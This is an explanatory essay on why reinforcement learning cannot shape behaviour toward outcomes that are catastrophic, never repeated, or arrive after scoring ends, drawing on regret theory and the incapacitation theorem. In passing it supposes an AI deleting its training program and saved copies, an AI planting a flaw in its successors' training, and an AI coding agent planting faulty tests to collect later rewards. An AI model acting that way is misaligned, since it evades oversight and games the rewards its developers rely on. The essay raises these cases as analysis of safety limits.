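# Why trial-and-error learning cannot train behavior on irreversible, never-repeated outcomes

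## How reinforcement learning turns outcomes into behavior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results, without being shown the correct action. Engineers use it to build programs that play games or control robots, and AI companies use it to adjust the large language models behind chatbots. Through repetition, the program becomes more likely to take actions that tend to be followed by high scores and less likely to take actions that tend to be followed by low scores.

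Some outcomes do not fit this scheme because they destroy the learner, happen only once, or come after the scoring has stopped. A concrete case and the rule that turns scores into changed behavior help explain why this matters.

### A robot on a table

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a table to reach a charging pad. It can take a short route along the edge, where a wheel can slip off, or a longer one through the middle.

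The program that steers the robot is called the agent. At each moment it receives observations (such as camera images and wheel speeds) and picks an action (such as driving forward or turning left). The rule it uses to pick is called the policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For a given observation, the network typically gives each action a probability, perhaps 70% forward, 20% left and 10% right, and the agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities.

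The designers assign a number, the reward, to each event. In this example, the robot gets +1 for reaching the pad, −1 for hitting the floor and 0 for everything else. One attempt at the crossing is an episode, which ends when the robot reaches the pad, hits the floor or runs out of time. The total reward collected in an episode is its return, so every return here is +1, −1 or 0. After each episode, a person puts the robot back at the start, which is called the reset.

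The robot also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Otherwise it would never find a better route than the first one that worked. A common method is to choose a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise take the action that looks best. Near the edge of a table, a random action will sometimes send the robot over.

### The update rule

Training aims to find parameters θ that maximize the expected return V(θ), which is the average return over every way an episode could go, weighted by probability. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, estimate the gradient of V (the direction in which a small change to θ would raise V fastest) and take a small step in that direction.

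There seems to be an obstacle. V depends on how the wheels grip and what happens at the drop, and the agent has no equations for either. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the standard way around it. The probability of a whole episode is a product: the probability of the starting position, then, for each step, the probability that the policy picks that action times the probability that the world responds as it does. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's own terms in that sum contain θ, so differentiating removes the physics of the table entirely. What remains is a quantity that the agent can estimate from N episodes:

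$$\nabla V(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

Here R_i is the return of episode i, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. For each action taken, the algorithm finds the change in parameters that would make that action more likely in that situation, multiplies it by the return of the episode, and averages over the episodes. It then adds this average, times a step size α, to the parameters. R. J. Williams published the simplest version in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

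As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the formula differentiates the probability of the sampled actions, not the physical trajectory. The physics can therefore be unknown or change abruptly, as at the edge of a table. But because the formula leaves out the physics, the penalty for a fall can enter the calculation only through R_i, the return of an episode that took place.

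### One update with numbers

To keep the arithmetic small, let the robot make a single choice per episode, between the edge route and the middle route, and let the policy have a single parameter θ. The probability of the edge route is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

With θ = 0 the two routes are equally likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p = 0.5 for the edge route and −p = −0.5 for the middle route. (It is negative for the middle because raising θ makes the middle less likely.) The robot runs four episodes:

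| Episode | Route | Result | Return | Gradient of log-probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edge | Falls | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Middle | Reaches pad | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Middle | Reaches pad | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Edge | Reaches pad | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The products sum to −1, so they average −0.25 over the four episodes. With a step size of 1, θ moves from 0 to −0.25, and the probability of the edge route drops from 50% to about 44%. The fall in episode 1 caused part of this drop because its negative return reversed the sign of the gradient. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how this reversal lowers the probability of the action that preceded the negative return.

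Four episodes are too few to average out luck. Suppose the robot had taken the edge three times and the middle once, and had reached the pad every time. The average would have been +0.25, and the dangerous route would have become more likely, at about 56%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with this estimator, the same return multiplies every action in an episode, so one lucky or unlucky run can move many probabilities in the same direction when episodes are longer. Repeating the process over many batches averages out the luck, but this takes many more episodes when the failure is rare.

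Modern algorithms reduce this noise. Many compare each return with a learned estimate of the expected return, so that an action becomes more likely only when it does better than expected. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used refinement, combines such an estimate with a limit on the size of its updates. According to *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the central term in all these methods is still the log-probability of the action.

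Another family of algorithms estimates how much return each action leads to and picks the action with the highest estimate, instead of adjusting action probabilities directly. The best known is Q-learning. Its estimates provably converge to the right values if, in the limit, the agent visits every combination of situation and action infinitely often, as Gammelli and colleagues note in a footnote. So this guarantee also depends on repetition, and the agent must repeat the worst actions as well as the best ones.

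### What the rule requires

An outcome can shape behavior in this way only if the agent took the action, the training process observed and scored what followed, and the situation comes up again.

Training can change the probability of an action the robot never tried, which makes it easy to overlook that direct reinforcement requires taking the action. Suppose that all four episodes go through the middle and reach the pad. The average is −0.5, and the probability of the edge route falls to about 38% because the two probabilities must sum to one. The figure would be the same whether the edge were lethal or a safe shortcut, because the calculation uses no information about the edge. A change in an action's probability counts as direct reinforcement here only if it happens because the training process observed and scored that action's own outcome.

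R_i has to be a number by the time the update runs, so it does not include outcomes that have not happened by then or that happened where no one can record them.

An agent needs a situation to recur, first so that repeated attempts can separate a good action from a lucky one, and then so that the improved probability of choosing the good action can affect what it does. The theory usually assumes this recurrence. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) states the assumption explicitly as a "restart model", in which the agent meets the environment in a series of episodes that each begin from the same distribution of starting positions. Given the current policy, each episode is also independent of the earlier ones. For the robot, this means that damage from a fall in one episode never carries over to the next. Simulators can provide such resets with almost no effort,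 but outside them someone has to repair the robot, and some things can't be repaired.

### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

In the first case, trying the action destroys or cripples the learner. A forager who dies from eating a death cap mushroom cannot learn to avoid them. Similarly, an AI agent with administrator rights over the computers that run its training could delete the training program and every saved copy of itself. The deletion would produce no return and no update to the agent's behavior.

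An outcome is missing in this first sense only when it destroys whatever would have learned from it. A video game character can die a million times during training because the learner is the training process, which survives each death. The forager's neighbors may also learn from what they saw, in which case the learner is the village, which is still there. Likewise, if engineers keep a backup and a log at another site, they can restore the deleted agent and score the deletion like any other mistake.

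An outcome can also belong to a situation that does not recur. A couple who sell the family farm may see how it turned out and regret it, but they will not face that decision again. If a government had an AI system negotiate the end of a particular war, someone could score the result and compute the update, but the update would adjust the probability of moves in a negotiation that is over. If the update helped the system in a later negotiation, that would be generalization, meaning competent behavior in a situation that differs from those in training.

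Uniqueness is the least clear-cut of the three cases because it is a matter of degree. The robot never sees exactly the same camera image twice, but a neural network responds in much the same way to images that are nearly the same. This is why, as Gammelli and colleagues write, an agent whose network generalizes well need not visit every combination of situation and action. A situation counts as repeated if a later instance is similar enough for practice to carry over. This is plainly true of tabletops but much less clear for wars and treaties, and much of the disagreement about what AI systems could do without practice is about whether it holds there.

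The remaining possibility is that the outcome arrives after the episode ends. A worker breathes in asbestos dust at twenty-five and falls ill at sixty. A coding agent receives its reward when its program passes the tests, and a year later attackers break in through a flaw the tests did not cover. The return only adds up rewards through the last step of the episode, so the break-in contributes nothing to it.

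Delay within an episode is a milder problem, because the outcome still reaches the return. Gammelli and colleagues list sparse and delayed rewards among the standard difficulties of the field, since it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions deserves the credit. Developers can sometimes bring outcomes from after an episode into the return by making episodes longer, or into later training by using last year's break-ins in next year's training. This works as long as there is another round of training and the harm can be left uncorrected until then.

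A single outcome can leave nobody to learn from it, happen only once, and come after a long delay. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but such a reaction would have killed everyone who might have learned from the mistake, and there was only one first test. All three problems would be present if, for instance, an AI system planted a flaw in the training of its successors that appeared only when nobody was in a position to correct it.

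### What follows, and what does not

The atomic test is an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), an early statement of the limit from outside machine learning. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He contrasts such risks with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents, which have happened many times and people have learned to manage by trial and error. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." His argument is about policy, and the learner is humankind rather than an algorithm, but the structure is the same as in the deleted training program.

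Bostrom concluded that such risks can be managed, but that this requires foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention. He allows that experience can help indirectly, because impacts by small meteors help people estimate the probability of a large one. But he adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

If an outcome never enters a scored episode, no reinforcement learning update can raise or lower the probability of an action because of that outcome. This follows from the form of the update rule, so a larger network or a faster computer does not change it. An agent may still behave competently when such an outcome is at stake, but that competence has to come from something other than experiencing the outcome. Most people, for example, keep well back from cliffs without ever having fallen off one.

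## Why an outcome missing from training leaves the policy unchanged

The update rule can use an outcome only if it occurs in a scored episode. Many possible outcomes never do, and for rare ones it is easy to calculate how often they will be missing.

### A loss that happens once in a million trials

Suppose an event has probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent. The chance that one episode passes without the event is 1 − p, so the chance that N episodes all pass without it is

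$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If the robot on the table has a 1% chance of falling each time it travels along the edge, 1,000 trips will almost certainly include a fall. If the chance is one in a million, 1,000 trips have a 99.9% chance of including no fall.

For example, a learner may have to choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1.0. The risky action gives 1.1, but one time in a million it also brings a penalty of 1,000,000. That penalty averages 1 per trial, so the risky action is worth about 0.1, a tenth as much as the safe one.

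If the learner tries the risky action 100,000 times, the chance that the loss never occurs is e^−0.1, or about 90%. In a run without the loss, the risky action yields a reward of exactly 1.1 every time, and the learner comes to prefer it. The algorithm is working correctly. The run would have produced the same returns, updates and policy if the loss had been impossible.

The other runs do not get the value right either. A single loss among 100,000 trials lowers the average to −8.9. The average over all possible runs equals the true value, 0.1, but no individual run comes close to it. A run with a loss leads the learner to choose the safe action, which happens to be correct. But if the loss had been only 50,000, the risky action would have been better, with a true value of 1.05, and a single loss would still have lowered its average to 0.6 and led the learner to avoid it.

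The number of trials that would settle the matter depends on how widely the payoffs vary. The variance of the risky action's payoff is roughly the probability of the loss times the square of its size, or 10^−6 × 10^12 = 10^6, so the standard deviation is 1,000. Averaging over N trials reduces the uncertainty to a standard error of 1,000/√N. The gap between the two actions is 0.9, and a common minimum for telling a gap from noise is two standard errors:

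$$\frac{2 \times 1{,}000}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx 4.9 \text{ million}$$

That is about 50 times as many trials as the learner had, and on average they would include five losses of a million each. All of them must be trials of the risky action, so an agent that takes it in one episode out of a hundred needs nearly 500 million episodes.

The figure of 5 million applies to a loss that happens without intermediate stages. When a disaster builds up in stages, temporal-difference learning can sometimes do much better than averaging the final results. This method estimates the value of each situation from the estimated value of the next one. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that, in systems with a finite number of states, one version of the method can estimate rare events far more efficiently than direct averaging.

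Splitting a rare disaster into stages can make its probability easier to estimate. If a disaster takes three steps, each with a 1% chance once the previous one has happened, its overall probability is one in a million. Engineers who can start attempts from each stage can estimate all three chances with a few thousand attempts per stage, then multiply them. But the learner still has to see the last step, the disaster itself, a few dozen times.

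### What a clean record proves

By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in N trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than about 3 in N. If the event has probability p in each independent trial, the probability that it never occurs in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100,000 trials without a loss, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the loss rate is no higher than about 3 in 100,000.

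Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their keyhole operations. They looked at published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

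After 100,000 trials without a loss, the risky action could still have a loss rate as high as 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the real rate. At that rate, the action would be worth −28.9. The risky action is better than the safe one only if its loss rate is below one in 10 million, and showing that would take 30 million trials without a loss.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the engineering press, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that demonstrating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a failure, which is 3 divided by the rate.

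The update rule has no term for this uncertainty. A clean trial of the risky action contributes a return of 1.1 whether it is the tenth or the ten-millionth. The rule of three also assumes that later trials resemble earlier ones, so a clean record on dry roads is weak evidence of safety on ice.

### Rare events in learning algorithms

Rarity also makes the gradient noisy. The penalty for a rare loss is zero in almost every episode, so only a handful of episodes carry information about its size. A lemma in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that if a reward is zero except when an event of probability p occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one episode is at most √p. This ratio is the average of the gradient in some direction divided by its root-mean-square size. For a one-in-a-million event, the limit is 0.001. Averaging over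 N episodes improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so it takes at least about a million episodes for the signal to match the noise.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a related result. Suppose that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and that individual gradients are about the same size in ordinary and dangerous moments. The variance of a gradient that engineers estimate from all the data is then at least 1/p times the variance of one that uses only the dangerous moments. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, but that is because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. They also point out that success makes the problem worse, since a safer car meets fewer of the events it would need in order to become safer still. (An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe may eventually even forget how bad it was.)

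Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events that happen regardless of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. In one test, they generated random environments in which the agent entered a rare state with probability 0.001 at each step. At that rate, an agent needs 2,300 steps to have a 90% chance of seeing the event at least once. They gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 steps for every step they gave their own method, and it still produced worse estimates.

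In their larger test, Frank and colleagues estimated the value of a fixed policy, rather than training one, on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and undelivered traffic brought heavy penalties. The ordinary estimates varied widely and converged slowly, but on longer runs they reached the same value as the new method. That method makes failures more common in a simulator and corrects for this in the calculation, so it requires a simulator and knowledge of the true failure rate.

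In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) tested whether a different kind of algorithm would do better. Their agent meets potential partners one at a time, and only a fraction p of them are ever willing to cooperate. When the agent meets a willing partner, it can try to make a deal or hold out for someone better. A deal gives a reward of up to 50 and ends the episode. The best strategy is to invest 10 units and accept only partners who invest at least as much. Episodes can last up to 100/p encounters, so an agent that kept holding out would meet about 100 willing partners on average, whether p was 1 or 0.1.

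The comparison tested proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method, against CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that computes no gradient. CMA-ES randomly generates 14 slightly different sets of parameters, runs each for one episode, and ranks them by return. It then shifts the distribution it samples from toward the best sets and generates the next 14. Each algorithm had 24 runs of 200,000 episodes for each value of p.

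All the methods came close to the maximum of 50 when every partner was willing. When only one partner in ten was willing, the evolution strategy still averaged 46.2, but the policy-gradient method fell to 35.7 with a large network and 24.9 with a small one. Many of the small networks ended up accepting any partner. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that most of the steps from which the policy-gradient method learned now had a reward of zero, which gave it poor gradients. The evolution strategy uses only the total reward for a whole episode, so encounters without a reward don't affect it in this way.

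However, the result depends on the episodes growing up to ten times longer as willing partners became scarcer, which kept the expected number of useful encounters the same. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that the evolution strategy's robustness was to be expected as long as each evaluation was long enough to sample the relevant partners.

An evolution strategy can learn despite long gaps between events, but it cannot learn from events that never occur. If every candidate had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in each episode, about 82% of 200,000-episode training runs would contain no disaster. Until a disaster happened, a reckless candidate would rank as high as a careful one, or higher if recklessness increased its reward. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly distinguish their rare events, which eventually occur, from rewards that depend on the agent's own behavior and may never come.

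### People who learn by sampling

People can make the same mistake when they have only their own experience to learn from. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for real money. Half read the odds, while the other half could sample payoffs by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

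In one of the six problems, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by sampling.

The students who sampled made a median of 15 draws per problem, and across the six problems 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected chose to gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than early ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

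Psychologists have disagreed about how much of this comes from sampling error and how much from the way people weigh what they have seen. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) attribute the sampling-error explanation to Fox and Hadar and look for an effect beyond it. Sampling error alone is enough to cause the problem in a learning algorithm.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the difference between reading the odds and sampling outcomes may help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, while few doctors have seen a case. The students who read the odds had not experienced the rare loss either, and knew about it only because someone had told them. A reward based only on what happened in an episode cannot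 provide information about outcomes that did not occur.

### The result of a one-off decision

With enough trials, the learner in the two-action example would eventually discover the loss, but a situation that occurs only once does not provide those trials.

Suppose a government must choose between two ways of ending a war. If history could be rerun many times, one approach would succeed 70% of the time and the other 40%, but nobody knows which is which. The government picks one at random, and it succeeds. The probability that it was the better approach rises from 50% to about 64%. If it had failed, the probability would have dropped to about 33%. Telling the two approaches apart at two standard errors would take about 20 attempts at each. With a single attempt, nobody finds out what the other approach would have led to.

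Suppose the negotiator is an AI system trained with a policy-gradient update, and the return is +1 for success and −1 for failure. If the policy is equally likely to choose either approach at first, the update has a 35% chance of making the worse approach more likely. This happens when the better approach fails or the worse one succeeds, and there are no later episodes to outweigh the wrong update.

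If one option always works and the other never does, a single trial is enough to tell them apart. People can also learn from how an event happened, not just from whether it went well. After a plane crash, for example, investigators may find the cracked part that caused it. The basic policy-gradient update uses only the return as information about the outcome.

A lesson, however clear, is useful only if there is another occasion to apply it. A crash investigation is useful because other aircraft of the same type are still flying. A lesson from the last negotiation of its kind can help only if it generalizes to some other task.

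### Costs that arrive after the cutoff

When an outcome comes late, the learner may have any number of trials and still never find out about it. Suppose a bank trains a program to approve loans and scores each episode on the fees earned in the same quarter. Approving a certain kind of loan brings in a fee of 1. Two years later the borrower defaults, which costs the bank 100. If T is the last step of the episode and r_t is the reward at step t, then

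$$\sum_{t \le T} r_t = 1, \qquad \sum_{\text{all } t} r_t = 1 - 100 = -99$$

The training process scores the approval as 1. In this example the default follows every approval, but a billion episodes would not reveal it. If declining the loan has a return of 0, more training only makes the program more likely to approve.

Training also cannot distinguish between two policies that choose actions in the same way up to the cutoff and differ only afterwards, even if one then behaves sensibly and the other disastrously. Their returns have the same distribution, however much training data is collected. In the gradient formula, the sum over t ends with the last step of the episode, so it has no term for later actions.

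An agent's behavior after the cutoff therefore depends on other causes, including its initial parameters, any earlier training on other data, and the behavior it learned within episodes, because the same network produces its actions before and after the cutoff. The resulting behavior is often good. For example, a robot that learned to sweep floors in ten-minute episodes will probably keep sweeping in the eleventh minute. But this relies on generalization, which the scores do not test.

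In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer that, once in use, writes the tests for its own future work. It could plant a faulty test, accept a low score on the current task, and collect easy high scores later. They consider this worry unfounded because training maximizes the reward for each task separately. Such training would indeed penalize the low score and give no credit for the later ones. But if a scheme did not lower the current task's score, training would neither encourage it nor remove it.

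Some algorithms partly compensate for cutting an episode short by adding an estimate of the reward still to come. But they learn this estimate from recorded rewards, so it will not reflect defaults if no episode ran long enough to include one. Even when episodes are long enough, many algorithms multiply rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 1,000 steps later counts as only about 0.004.

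### Dead ends

Longer episodes also give an attempt more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of leading into a dead end from which the agent can no longer succeed. The chance of getting through is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

Only about 0.6% of attempts survive, and the agent can learn what success looks like only from those. With 200 steps, about one attempt in 28,500 survives. Barak and Edelman use the same reasoning to argue that reinforcement learning has trouble with long tasks.

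If a batch contains no successes, there may be no differences in score to learn from. Developers of language models often have the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the gradient is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model's ability.

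A learner can also lose a signal it once had. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied policy-gradient methods in repeated auctions, where a sharp threshold separates winning bids from losing ones. Some policies improved substantially, then fell to a reward near zero, where they rarely sampled the outcomes they could have learned from. Controlling update size helped the simplest algorithm, but some runs of a more complex one still collapsed.

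Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried to train a model on a graph-search task that it could not initially solve. They tested methods that reward the model more often, encourage varied attempts, or better assign credit to individual steps. None of these worked if the model never produced a correct answer. But when they added easier examples to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard task too, with no change to the algorithm.

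Partial credit can also help a model produce the successes it needs to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the researchers first rewarded a model for the fraction of tests that its programs passed. After this warm-up, under 1% of its programs passed every test, but that was enough to begin training on full success.

In both experiments, the model could fail at the hard task as often as necessary, and once it succeeded, training could reinforce that success directly. An agent that gets only one attempt at the real task would have to rely entirely on what it had learned from easier tasks.

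## Why no learner can guarantee good results when some mistakes are permanent

A model that fails at a graph search can try again. Other failures leave an agent in what researchers call a trap, a state from which it can never again reach a good outcome. A short proof shows that if an environment may contain traps, no learning rule can guarantee a good result unless the agent has some information about where they are.

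### Two untried actions

Suppose an agent has two buttons and has never pressed either. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 at every later step, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent has observed nothing that would help it tell which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

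The agent could be in either of two worlds. In world L the left button is the good one, and in world R the right button is. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with a reference policy, in this case the best policy for the world it is in. If the learner presses the left button with probability q, its expected regret after T steps is

$$\text{regret in L} = (1-q)\,T, \qquad \text{regret in R} = q\,T$$

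An agent presses left with some probability q, which must be the same in world L and world R because the agent has seen the same things in both. If T is the total attainable reward and the wrong button permanently forfeits all of it, the agent's expected loss is (1 − q)T in world L, where left is correct, and qT in world R, where right is correct. These losses add up to T for any q, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A learner that always presses left loses nothing in world L and everything in world R. Flipping a coin loses half the attainable reward on average in both worlds, and no rule has a better worst case.

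Learning theorists usually count an algorithm as successful if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step shrinks toward zero. An agent that could switch buttons would easily meet this standard. It would press one, switch if the reward was 0, and lose at most 1 in total. When the choice is permanent, an agent that chooses by coin flip has an expected loss of 0.5 per step, no matter how long it runs.

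Waiting does not help either. Suppose there is a single button, which leads to heaven in one world and hell in the other, and the agent collects 0.5 per step until it presses the button. If it presses after τ steps, its regret is 0.5τ in the good world, where it should have pressed at once, and 0.5(T − τ) in the bad world, where it should never have pressed. These add up to T/2 for every τ, even if the agent never presses (τ = T), so its regret is at least T/4 in one of the two worlds. As Plaut and colleagues explain, the agent can neither neglect an untried action, because it could lead to paradise, nor risk it, because it could lead to disaster.

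In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar pair of worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 every time and action b ends all reward forever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of these worlds.

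This result rules out a guarantee of success, but an agent may still press the right button. Outside such examples, an agent usually has clues before it acts, such as a warning label or a bad smell. The example leaves out all such information.

### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Reinforcement learning theory contains many proofs that some algorithm keeps regret low. These proofs either assume that no mistake is permanent or define success so that permanent mistakes do not count.

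The simplest assumption is that the environment resets after every episode. An agent that presses the wrong button then loses one episode's reward and chooses correctly from then on.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do without resets but assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. They measure how long this takes by the environment's diameter, D. For each pair of states, they find the policy that gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. In an environment with S states and A actions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their algorithm after T steps is at most

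$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

This grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average loss per step falls toward zero. But the number of steps needed to guarantee a given average loss grows at least as fast as D². If the time needed to repair the worst accident sets the environment's diameter D, and that repair takes ten times as long, the guarantee requires at least a hundred times as many steps. If nobody can repair the damage, D is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

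Jaksch and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a better algorithm could improve the bound. For any algorithm, there is an environment of diameter D in which the expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), once T is large enough. They write that a finite diameter seems necessary for interesting regret bounds relative to an optimal policy.

Their algorithm uses optimism in the face of uncertainty. It works out which environments fit the data so far and acts as if the most rewarding of them were real. This is a sensible way to explore when mistakes are reversible, since an agent that was too hopeful soon finds out. But an optimistic agent will also press a button that might lead to heaven, even when pressing it could be a permanent mistake.

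An agent can recover by returning to the same level of reward, even if it never returns to the same state. Someone whose house burns down never gets that house back, but may live just as well in another. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still attainable after any finite sequence of actions. In such environments, an agent's average reward can repeatedly come arbitrarily close to the best average, but it might not stay close.

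Ryabko and Hutter also require recovery to be fast. They imagine one person who makes k poor decisions before learning how the world works, and another who acts perfectly from the start. The first person must be able to catch up with the second, apart from a loss that becomes negligible compared with k as k grows. If every environment on a list meets this condition, one policy can reach the best long-run average reward in all of them, even if the list is infinite.

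Theorists can also keep the traps and change the definition of regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner with an optimal policy that starts in the same place and then follows its own path. A more forgiving definition compares the two only from the states the learner reaches. Every action in hell has a reward of 0, so once a learner has pressed the wrong button, no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent counts as successful by this measure.

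Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. Suppose an agent chooses at random among ten actions in 1% of its steps, and one of the ten is always fatal. It then has at least a one in 1,000 chance of dying at each step, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 steps.

### An agent that tries everything

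Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting even a forgiving definition of success can doom an agent. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from wherever it has ended up. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if this happens with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. This class includes environments that never restart and contain traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter had earlier constructed such an agent, Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

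The theorem also assumes that, in the agent's real environment, the value of its future does not approach 1, where 1 means maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as it also keeps receiving rewards below the maximum.

Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting into recognizable situations where following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. It becomes inaccessible if the agent stops getting into such situations.

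The proof first shows that the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often. Suppose it has endless opportunities to lean out over the edge of a roof but does so only seven times. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that leaning out an eighth time would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never leans out an eighth time, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, it collects less than the maximum reward in both, even though in the second it could always get the maximum by leaning out once more. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same reasoning works for any number in place of seven and any computable plan in place of leaning out.

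The rest of the argument uses the same arithmetic as for rare losses. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of being fatal, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about one in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

Exploring less and less often does not save the agent if it still explores infinitely often. Suppose it explores with probability 1/t at step t, and half of its explorations are fatal. Its chance of surviving a million steps is about 1 in 1,800, and the chance keeps falling toward zero as it continues. If it explored with probability 1/t², it would have about a 36% chance of surviving forever, but it would explore fewer than two times on average, too few to guarantee that it learns anything.

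If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second result incapacitation. They grant that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, they argue, losing every means of destroying itself would mean a huge loss of capacity, since even a pen gives a person the means to do it. That argument is an interpretation and not part of the proof, since the theorem would be satisfied both by an agent in a padded cell and by one that had made its surroundings perfectly safe.

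The theorem also gives no time by which the event must happen. And it applies only to agents with a guarantee covering every computable environment, which no commercial robot or chatbot has. (Cohen and colleagues do also prove a slightly weaker version for agents that become optimal only on average over time.)

Agents that stop exploring are outside its scope. One is AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter. It assigns a probability to every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example of how such an agent can stop exploring. A familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. An unfamiliar action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the change never comes. Each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's.

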